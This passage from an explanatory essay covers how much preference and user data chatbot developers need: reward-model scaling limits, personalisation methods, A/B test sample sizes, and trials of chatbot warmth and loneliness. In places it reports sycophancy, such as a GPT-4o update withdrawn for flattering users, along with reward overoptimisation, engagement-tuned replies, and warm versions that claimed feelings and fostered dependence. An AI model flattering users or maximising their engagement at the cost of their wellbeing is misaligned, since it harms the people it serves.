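The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If K is small, so the chatbot must stay close to its starting point, and there is already plenty of data, more comparisons won't help. Giving the chatbot even more freedom when it already has a lot and data is scarce won't help either, and will probably lead to overoptimisation. K should therefore grow with the data and be about log M.

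The argument assumes for simplicity that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about the others, so picking one of them gives average quality in expectation. At best, the developer finds the best of the 2M. Very high values are rare on a bell curve, so the best of a large group isn't much better than the best of a small one. The best of 100 draws averages 2.5σ above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9σ above it. In general, the best of m draws averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

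The limit on divergence works in a similar way. A model that may diverge by K nats can do about as well as one that generates e^K answers and keeps the best, and the best of e^K draws is at most σ√(2K) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues prove this by showing that for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The proof for the data limit has the same form, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Here p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, because a comparison between two pasta recipes says nothing about how to fix a printer. Together these give

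gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A developer can get close to this upper limit by taking √(2M) answers and comparing every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks the whole group. Picking the best of √(2M) answers instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm, so for large datasets the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. This method works even if judges make random mistakes, because the best answers still win most of their comparisons. Both results assume that the developer picks the pairs in advance. Choosing each pair based on earlier judgments should do better, but not enormously better in this simplified setting, because the upper limit is so close.

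Suppose data are the limit, and a developer goes from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000. Ignoring the constants, the attainable gain is multiplied by

√(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √(13.8 / 9.2) = 1.22

A hundred times as much data therefore increases the improvement over the starting model by about 22%. Doubling the improvement from 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶ comparisons, more than a million for every person alive.

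To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that the 70-billion-parameter reward model had labelled. They had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gain it reached before overoptimisation set in. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noise-free, and 95–96% when random errors flipped about a third of them.

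The test clearly rules out gains that grow in proportion to the data or to its square root. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, those curves explained only 57% and 80% of the variation. The evidence for the square root of log M in particular is much weaker, because a curve based on plain log M explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for the square root of log M, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root of log M fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. In the example above, plain log M would multiply the gain by 1.5 instead of 1.22. The fitted curves also include a constant term, so the 1.22 comes from the theory and not from the measurements.

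Another weakness is that no people took part in the experiment. The simulated errors were random, while human errors often go in the same direction, for example towards longer answers. Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but reinforces shared ones. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, and their experiment can't show whether AI judgements can replace human ones.

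### Fifteen million forum pairs

Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, ran the largest of these experiments on human judgements. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and tested how well the models predicted preferences elsewhere.

The models kept getting better at detecting errors as they were given more data. The tests for this pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a factual mistake or goes off topic. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the largest model improved steadily, but the smallest didn't improve at all. On predicting subjective judgements of which answer was better, performance quickly levelled off as data increased, and in some cases got worse.

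Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on subjective tests mainly to style. Many people favour long answers with headings and bullet points. As training went on, the models came to rely less on such features, which lowered their scores on tests where the judges still rewarded that style. When the team adjusted the results for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, so style had been hiding the benefit of a larger model. But more training data still brought no improvement, which the team calls an open question. Style also had little effect on the results for HelpSteer2, which used trained annotators, yet the models didn't improve there either.

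### The noise ceiling

Another possible explanation is that the models had nothing left to learn. People disagree with each other and are inconsistent in their own choices, so even the best possible predictor would get some of those choices wrong. Its accuracy is called the noise ceiling.

Researchers usually estimate it from how often two people agree. In the study of research reports, two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, a second round of judgements matched the first 67.4% of the time on average, ranging from 57% for Serbian to 77% for Russian.

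The study of research reports treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. That conclusion is probably too generous, because a predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, 82.7% of experts prefer the same report. Two random experts will then agree 71.4% of the time (0.827² + 0.173²), but a predictor that always picks the majority's choice will match a random expert 82.7% of the time. The ceiling is as low as 71% only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The truth is likely somewhere between these two cases, so 71% agreement implies a ceiling between 71% and 83%. For the Aya figure, the range is 67% to 80%.

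These ranges can be compared with Wang and colleagues' results on the choices of ordinary users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge two chatbots' answers against each other. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs predicted 62.8% of the choices correctly. A model of the same size trained on 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a collection made for training chatbots, reached 65.5%. The best result, 68.9% with the adjustment for style, came from a 72-billion-parameter model trained first on the forum data and then on RLHFlow.

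If Arena visitors agree with each other about as often as the annotators in the other studies, then 68.9% could be close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it. The forum-trained model, at 62.8%, had certainly not reached the ceiling, since a model of the same size scored higher with other data. A ceiling also can't explain why some results got worse with more data, because a model that reaches it should level off. Both points favour the authors' broader suspicion that forum voters and chatbot users want somewhat different things. Noise probably does explain why all the scores are in the sixties and why improvements are so small. Without the forum data, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% after training on the 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 68.1% after training on RLHFlow's 800,000. It gained 3.3 points from more than a hundred times as much data, though the two datasets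 also differ in quality.

If the problem is partly a mismatch, a small set of relevant comparisons may be more useful than a huge set that is poorly matched to the task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. General-purpose reward models predicted 58.8% of people's clear preferences. A simple model that weighed about a dozen features of each answer, such as whether it made unwarranted assumptions about the user, predicted 72.8%. It learned from fewer than 300 comparisons, none from the people it was tested on.

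Developers can measure the average preference precisely even when a noise ceiling limits how well a system can predict a single judgement. If 10,000 randomly chosen people each compare the same two answers, A and B, the share who prefer A will be accurate to within about one percentage point, however much they disagree.

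## How much must a system know about one person?

Even a precise average doesn't show what a particular user wants, so a system also needs some data about her. A handful of her choices can improve its predictions a lot if the developer already has data from many other people.

Preferences come in patterns. People who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too, so one preference is a clue to the other. A system built on data from thousands of users only has to work out which pattern a new user fits, rather than learn her tastes from scratch.

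### Eight types of user

Suppose users differ only in whether they prefer long or short answers, formal or casual ones, and technical or plain ones. If the eight resulting types are equally common, identifying a user's type takes three bits of information. Three yes-or-no questions would be enough if people always answered according to type.

They don't, so suppose a user's choice matches her type 75% of the time. By the same formula as for repeated comparisons, each answer then carries at most

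1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.19 bits

The system needs at least about 16 answers (3 divided by 0.19) to identify her type with confidence. A simple method needs more. If the system asks five questions about each trait and goes with the majority, it gets all three traits right only 72% of the time. To reach 95%, it has to ask 15 questions about each trait, or 45 in total.

But it can make useful predictions well before then:

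| Answers from the user | Chance of getting all three traits right | Accuracy in predicting her next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 60% | 67% |
| 15 | 72% | 70% |
| 45 | 95% | 74% |

The noise ceiling for this user is 75%, because she departs from her type a quarter of the time. Her first three answers take the system's accuracy halfway from guessing to that ceiling, and the next 42 raise it by slightly less than the first three did.

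The developer can do this only because earlier users have revealed the three traits and which questions relate to them. Without that knowledge, a user's choice between two emails would not help predict her choice between two recipes.

### Shared features and personal weights

Real people don't fall neatly into eight types. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use sliding scales instead. Each answer has a value for each of several features, which are the same for everyone, and each user has a personal weight for each feature. The score of an answer for a given user is then

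score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where the f's describe the answer and the w's describe the user.

For example, suppose answer A has a value of 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while answer B has 1 for each. Anna's weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so A scores 2 for her and B scores 1.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she will choose A about 62% of the time. Ben dislikes detail and values warmth, with weights of −0.5 and 1. A scores −1 for him and B scores 0.5, so he will choose A about 18% of the time.

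The system learns the features during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose them in advance. The training data are ordinary comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous code for the person who made it. Training adjusts the features and each person's weights together to fit everyone's choices as well as possible. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the system estimates only her weights. This takes few examples because there are few weights, 32 in one version.

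Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method mainly on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the system predicted around 70% of that user's choices on other pairs. Ten comparisons can't have revealed all 13 of the user's preferences, because there are 8,192 possible combinations. If they are equally likely, identifying one takes 13 bits of information, and ten comparisons provide at most ten. The system adapted well after thirty comparisons, and further comparisons improved it only slightly.

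The anonymous codes mattered a great deal. When the team took a reward model trained on comparisons without codes and refitted its last layer to each new user's ten choices, it did no better than the unmodified model, apparently because its features didn't capture how people differ. Two general-purpose language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when shown the same ten choices. That may be partly because the users in this test chose between answers by counting adverbs, which few real people do.

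No individual people took part in these tests. In the most realistic one, Barreto and colleagues used reward models trained on human judgements as simulated users. With 50 comparisons from each simulated user, the method matched or beat the non-personalised model in most cases.

### Why variety among users matters

A developer who can afford 10,000 comparisons has to choose between asking many people a few questions each and asking a few people many. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a reward model's errors on new users can differ from its errors in training. With m people giving n comparisons each, the main part of this limit is proportional to

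√((W/n + B)/m)

where W measures how much the errors vary for one person, and B how much they vary between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the part due to W. The part due to B shrinks only if the developer recruits more people.

If the total number of comparisons is fixed at k = m × n, the expression becomes √((W + nB)/k), which is smallest when n is 1. If W and B are equal, the limit for 100 people with 100 comparisons each is about seven times as high as for 10,000 people with one each. But a developer who wants to personalise needs at least a few comparisons from each person, because one choice per person can't show which preferences go together.

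Recruiting many people who are all alike also doesn't help. If everyone in the training data likes warmth as much as they like humour, their choices show how much they like the two together, but the system can't separate one preference from the other. It will then have trouble finding the right answers for someone who wants warmth without jokes.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a precise condition. Users' weights must vary in enough directions to cover every difference between answers that could change which answer is best for someone. Kang measures regret, the total amount by which the chosen answers fall short of each user's best one. If the condition holds, even a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates has regret that never exceeds a fixed limit. Otherwise, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion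 to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same condition also reduces the amount of stored data needed. If it holds, the number of comparisons needed to bring the expected regret below ε grows as log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in regret requires a fixed number of extra comparisons. Without this rate, a tenfold reduction might require ten times as many comparisons.

This is "fast" only in how the numbers grow. Kang's main simulation had 10 users and ran for 400,000 rounds, and the regret visibly flattened within the first 200,000. That is up to 20,000 comparisons per user, though the system also had to learn the shared features from scratch. The proofs cover a fixed set of users and assume that one answer to each prompt is best for each user by a clear margin. Kang also notes that some studies of real systems report gains from personalisation, while others find that a single model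 for everyone does as well or better.

### What three choices can reveal

Another approach is to have a language model infer a user's preferences from a few of her earlier choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this. It uses the choices to write a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria for the current question, then scores each answer against those criteria.

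They tested it on data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, which earlier researchers had selected because the choices seemed to depend on personal taste. Accuracy varied with the number of earlier choices, each a pair of answers with the preferred one marked:

| Earlier choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

An ordinary reward model, trained on the same population but with no information about the individual, scored 67.2%. The personalised system did worse than this with one or two earlier choices from the user, and about five points better with three.

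Zhang and colleagues argue that a single choice may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern, while three are just enough to show whether someone is consistent. Three choices don't reveal everything about a person, however, and the system still got more than a quarter of its predictions wrong. Some of those errors must be due to people's inconsistency, but the accuracy figure can't show how many.

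The test was also too small to detect a gain of a point or two from a fourth choice, because each accuracy has a standard error of around two points. Nobody tested the effect of ten or a hundred choices.

The three choices also contained more information than the system extracted in a single analysis. When Zhang and colleagues had it analyse the same three choices 32 times and averaged the scores, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.6%. On PRISM, a larger dataset with 720 users, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.7%. The levelling off therefore partly reflects the method's limits.

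People also want different things at different times, such as brief answers while driving and more expressive ones while chatting. Zhang and colleagues used their method to analyse the same user for two questions. For a music recommendation, it gave 10 of 100 points to creativity and none to philosophical engagement. For a question about moral responsibility, it gave 15 points to philosophical engagement and openness, and creativity had no points of its own. Three choices can't cover every situation in which someone uses a chatbot, and they reveal far less than the long interviews some researchers use to build simulated copies of individuals.

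Data from similar users helped a little. Adding scores based on eight similar users to 16 analyses of the user's own choices raised accuracy from 73.9% to 75.9%, which is within the margin of error, and from 66.7% to 68.1% on PRISM. Scores from similar users alone gave 66.9% accuracy, slightly below the ordinary reward model, and adding 16 similar users instead of eight made the results worse. Data from similar users evidently works better as a supplement to someone's own choices than as a replacement.

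### Asking the right questions

A system has no earlier choices to learn from when a user is new, which is known as the cold-start problem. One solution is to ask her a few questions before answering. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE that chooses those questions. CAPE first learns which preferences tend to go together from the complete profiles of many users. With a new user, it picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, updates its estimate of all her preferences, and repeats.

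In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving, and CAPE has each rate how much they want a conversational tone. One answers 5 out of 5, so the next question is about humour, while the other answers 1 and gets a question about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each user's real preferences, including the second user's preference for structured format.

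Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions, with 50 simulated users per question. Each user cared about only two to four of the 15 or so preferences the system could ask about. A language model then wrote an answer based on CAPE's estimate, and a language-model judge scored how well it suited the user. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 means no better than a generic answer and 100 means as good as one written with full knowledge of the user.

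With five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8, while a language model that learned to ask questions by trial and error averaged 68.5. That model's training scored only the final answer, so it couldn't learn which questions had been useful. On the mathematics problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions.

Assuming that everyone had average preferences, without asking them anything, scored 75.5 across the four areas. This beat the trained questioner and came within about five points of CAPE. Even on questions chosen because people's preferences varied, most of the benefit came from knowing the population's preferences.

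CAPE's remaining advantage came mainly from the learned links between preferences. Without those links, its scores stayed close to the population average, because the system learned about only one preference from each answer. With the links, five randomly chosen questions closed 21% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge, and five well-chosen ones closed 24%. Choosing well saved the user about one question. CAPE also needed only about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the trained questioner.

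Choosing questions carefully matters more when more of the possible questions would reveal little. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators, where a user picks her favourite of four pictures. Her choice can provide up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two pictures, but it reveals little if the pictures differ only in ways she doesn't care about. The paper's main method plans the whole set of questions in advance so that the pictures differ in as many relevant ways as possible.

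A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, simulated users with ten different tastes, such as film noir and watercolour. The method predicted about 60% of their later choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and its accuracy stayed near that level as the number of training rounds fell from 50 to 10. With random questions, accuracy dropped with fewer rounds. But each round involved six choices, so even 10 rounds required 60, and few people would make that many before they start using an image generator.

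Both studies used only simulated users. Real users misunderstand questions, change their minds, and may not know what they want until they see it. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover noisy or changing preferences. They also point out that a system can still face a cold start with a long-time user when she brings a new kind of task, since someone who likes rigorous proofs in mathematics may not want the same rigour in biology.

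### What personalisation costs

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the results depended heavily on how much people disagreed. In one dataset, five paid annotators chose between pairs of summaries. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on 49% of the pairs, but the majority's choice matched each annotator's 81–87% of the time. Personalising could therefore add little, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well.

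In the second dataset, eight reward models stood in for users, and the majority agreed with one of them only 33% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's choices failed to capture this user's preferences, a failure that average accuracy can hide. A model trained only on this user's choices did capture them, and a method that combined shared and personal data succeeded only partly.

Dong and colleagues also tested how well systems adapted to new users in this dataset. The best method, group preference optimisation, trained a model to predict many users' preferences from a few examples each. With 30 to 300 pairs from a new user, this model was nearly as accurate as one trained on about 100,000 pairs from that user. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on using a single model for everyone.

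The same method failed to learn individual preferences on the third dataset, even with more data. The simulated users in that dataset had opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, much like the eight types above. A developer therefore can't assume that 30 or 300 pairs will be enough for a different group of users. Real people would probably require more pairs, because two of the three datasets used simulated users who were perfectly consistent.

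Personalising a model can also weaken its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning tests and trained it further on individual users' choices. On the two simulated datasets, it got better at predicting those choices, but its results on the safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Training on the summary dataset caused little change. Presumably, training on users' choices about style did nothing to maintain the model's ability to reject dangerous or illogical answers, so that ability declined. Methods that change only a few personal weights might do less damage, but this experiment didn't test them.

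### Learning from what people already do

Many services can learn about people from records of their behavior, without asking them anything. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted personal traits from the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. They reduced tens of thousands of liked pages to 100 patterns, then based their predictions on how closely each person's likes matched each pattern. The method could tell a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time when given one of each, and a gay man from a straight man 88% of the time.

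Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell then measured how many likes a program needs to judge someone's personality better than people who know them, in *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015). They compared both the program's predictions and the judgements of people who knew the volunteers with the volunteers' own answers to a personality questionnaire. On average, the program needed ten likes to outperform a colleague, 70 to outperform a friend or flatmate, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse. The comparison favoured the program, because it had been fitted to questionnaire answers from tens of thousands of other people, while the friends and relatives had no such training. Even with all the likes, the correlation between its predictions and people's own answers was only 0.56, far from a perfect match. Knowing someone's personality also doesn't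 necessarily make it easier to persuade them.

Short-video apps collect such traces much faster, because every video produces a new observation. For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021), the Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts, gave each an interest, and had them linger on matching videos without liking or commenting. TikTok identified many of the interests in under two hours. One account lingered on sad videos, and after 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. That is about one observation every ten seconds, whereas a person would need hours to compare 224 pairs of chatbot answers.

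The accounts made the task easier than usual because their interests never changed or faded. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues used real users' viewing records to estimate that between a third and a half of the first 1,000 videos people saw reflected the app's guesses about their interests, judging by how closely the videos resembled ones those people had engaged with before. So an app can detect a strong interest within an hour, but half or more of a new user's feed may still be exploration after several hundred videos.

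Even a long history doesn't show what someone wants right now. A person who usually watches the same few creators may want something new on Saturday nights. Stanford University's *Behavioral insights enhance AI-driven recommendations* describes how Yuyan Wang, a marketing researcher there, and three colleagues at Google tried to deal with this on YouTube. Their system first predicts whether a user has come for familiar creators or new ones, then chooses videos to suit. It predicts this from behaviour YouTube already records, so it needs no extra data or survey.

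The change increased the number of people using YouTube each day by 0.05%, or one extra person for every 2,000. The researchers say this was one of the largest improvements in the platform's recent experiments, and that users' overall enjoyment rose too. Wang concludes that the system needed a better structure rather than more data. The result supports the claim about structure better than the claim about data, because Stanford University reports no comparison with a version of the old system that had more data. Still, a simple idea about why people open the app improved the recommendations even at a company that already has an enormous amount of data.

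## How many users does it take to test a change?

A gain of one extra daily user in every 2,000, like YouTube's, is too small to notice without an experiment. Developers look for such changes with A/B tests, and the number of users they need depends mostly on the size of the effect and how common the outcome is. A few hundred users per group can be enough to detect a big jump in how many people come back, while detecting a modest rise in a rare harm can take more than half a million.

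### From random assignment to decision

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's new users come back after 30 days, and the company wants to know whether a new version does better. It first decides the smallest change it cares about, say one percentage point. It then assigns each new user at random to the old or the new version and keeps her on it for the whole test. After 30 days, it counts how many users in each group came back.

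Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, but they will still differ a little by luck. With 33,600 users in each group, about 10,080 should return to the old version, and 10,416 to the new one if it raises retention to 31%, a gap of 336 people. Luck alone typically produces a gap of about 119 people, which is called the standard error.

By convention, the company treats a gap as real if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which here means a gap of about 233 people. If the new version really is one point better, the gap will exceed 233 in about 80% of such tests, a percentage called the test's power. In the other 20%, the company will miss the improvement.

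The usual rule for the number of users per group, n, builds in both conventions:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the share of users with the outcome (0.3), and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting (0.01, or one percentage point). The term p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies between users. The 16 comes from the two conventions. A measured gap has to be 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% threshold, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total, to pass 80% of the time. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n users each is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting δ to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ², or about 16p(1 − p)/δ².

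With 30% retention, the rule gives these numbers:

| Change in retention | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 340 |
| 5 points | 1,340 |
| 2 points | 8,400 |
| 1 point | 33,600 |
| 0.5 points | 134,400 |
| 0.1 points | 3.4 million |

As with comparisons, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many users. A company with 10,000 users per group can reliably detect only changes of about 1.8 points or more.

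YouTube's improvement was much smaller than anything in the table. If half the people in a test open the app on a given day, a 0.05% increase is 0.025 percentage points, and the rule gives 64 million users per group. Companies need fewer users if they know how each one behaved before the test, because they can subtract the existing differences. If past behaviour has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, they need only 36% as many users. This doesn't help with new users, who have no past behaviour.

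Even a large test can mislead if the company analyses it badly. If the company checks 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first good one also makes a lucky result more likely. The company has to count everyone it assigned to each version, including people who left. Otherwise, a version that drives away its unhappy users will seem to have made users happier.

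### Chai's tests on live users

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early set of such tests. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. In the new version, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one the user saw. The control group had the same chatbot without the reward model.

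The team trained the reward model on what users did, without paying anyone to compare replies. One label recorded whether the user kept talking after a reply, and another whether the user pressed the button to get a different one. Chai also asked users to rate about 5% of replies, but 84% of the ratings were four stars out of four. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by 10% at most.

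Chai's dataset has 50 million rows. Each row is a partial conversation ending with a reply from the chatbot, so one long conversation appears many times. The team trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million rows. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. With 24 million rows, conversations were about 50% longer than in the control group, though roughly 14 percentage points of that gain came from letting the reward model read more of each conversation. Aouad and colleagues measured the same pattern of diminishing returns with a simulated judge instead of real users.

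Most of these tests took 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. A few very long conversations can distort the average conversation length. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A single conversation of that length would raise the average of 10,000 conversations by half a message. The curve the team used to illustrate this long tail has no finite average, so the average might never stabilize, even with a larger sample. The team therefore left out conversations of more than 100 messages, so its results exclude the heaviest use.

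For retention, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. One of these tests compared three reward models with the control group:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of the control group came back after 30 days, an increase of 30.3% would bring that to about 13%. Chai didn't publish the actual retention rates. At a rate of 10%, a test with groups of 10,000 users could reliably detect a relative change of 12% or more, about the size of the smallest gain in the table. The gap between the two larger gains could easily be due to chance, since each has a margin of error of 4.5 points.

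The paper's best evidence is for the gain of over 30% in retention, which is large and comes from a randomised test. According to the abstract, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" the retention gain, but the detailed results don't support that link. None of them shows a 70% increase, and the reward model behind the retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

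*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper, points out that retention may not match what developers care about. It instead measures the share of each group chatting at a given time, and fits a curve of the form αt^γ, where t is time. One chatbot can beat another by starting higher (a larger α) or by losing users' interest more slowly (a γ closer to zero). These measures describe engagement more fully than retention alone, but they don't show whether people are better off.

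### When a quick measure stands in for a slow one

In Chai's experiment, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Developers are tempted to use conversation length to predict 30-day retention because they can measure length in hours, while measuring retention takes at least 30 days. Irvine and colleagues normally ran a retention test only if a new reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length. The model that learned from requests for another reply raised length by just 3.6%, so it would probably not have qualified. They tested its effect on retention anyway because they suspected that it might improve retention in some other way.

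XiaoIce's developers recognised that a chatbot can prolong a conversation without pleasing the user. A change that lengthens conversations therefore won't necessarily bring people back. Users who have longer conversations may still return more often, because keen users tend to do both. To justify using conversation length as a substitute for retention, a developer needs a set of past experiments in which the two rose or fell together, but most companies have few experiments long enough to check this.

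Retention is itself a proxy if the developer cares about users' well-being. Loneliness and dependence change over weeks or months, and a product can bring people back without helping them. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, even though it had done well in A/B tests.

A UK trial provides the clearest experimental evidence that first impressions mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They controlled the warmth by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user. The team randomly assigned 2,028 adults to these versions for short conversations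 every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet people who had talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also expressed more interest in having an AI companion in the future.

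A developer who tested these versions for one day would have chosen a warm one, overestimated its long-term appeal by nearly a factor of three, and missed the growing attachment. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers who train a chatbot on comparisons of single answers have the same problem, because they collect people's judgements when warmth is most appealing.

### Trials that measure loneliness

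For a score such as loneliness, the sample-size rule becomes n ≈ 16/d², where n is the number of people per group and d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically differ). Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 180 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600. Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring each person before and after the change, since people who start out lonely tend to stay lonely.

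In one of the first large trials, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. By the simple rule, a comparison of two such groups can detect only effects of about 0.38 standard deviations or larger, though combining groups and adjusting for people's starting scores makes the analysis more sensitive.

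For the same amount of use, people with either voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. But comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment, because the version affected how much people used the chatbot. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Someone who types for ten minutes a day may therefore be a different sort of person from someone who talks for ten.

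Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the trial, even after the team adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Someone having a bad month might feel lonelier and use ChatGPT more often, without either causing the other.

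Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly overall. Because every group used a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The trial can compare versions of ChatGPT, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people more or less lonely.

Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this problem by recruiting another 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and answered the same questions a month later. People in the other study who spent the month discussing emotional topics had about the same emotional health as those who talked to the AI once, while people who discussed politics did slightly better. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

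Their randomised comparison of warm and cold versions is much stronger. It found no difference in emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out a large average effect over four weeks, but not harm to a few people. If one user in twenty got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would change by only 0.05 standard deviations.

The team therefore also looked at individuals and found that about 23% of participants liked the AI less over time while missing it more when conversations ended, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that a warm version produces one extra case for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one. By the usual rule, reliably detecting a difference that size takes about 1,450 people per group. They had roughly 800, so confirming the estimate would take a larger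 trial.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned people to stop for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

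The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the break ended. Participants who had taken the longer break also felt more competent and more in control of their lives by then, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. If these effects are real, a two-week study would have missed them. But the team measured several outcomes at each stage, and only 442 people answered the final survey.

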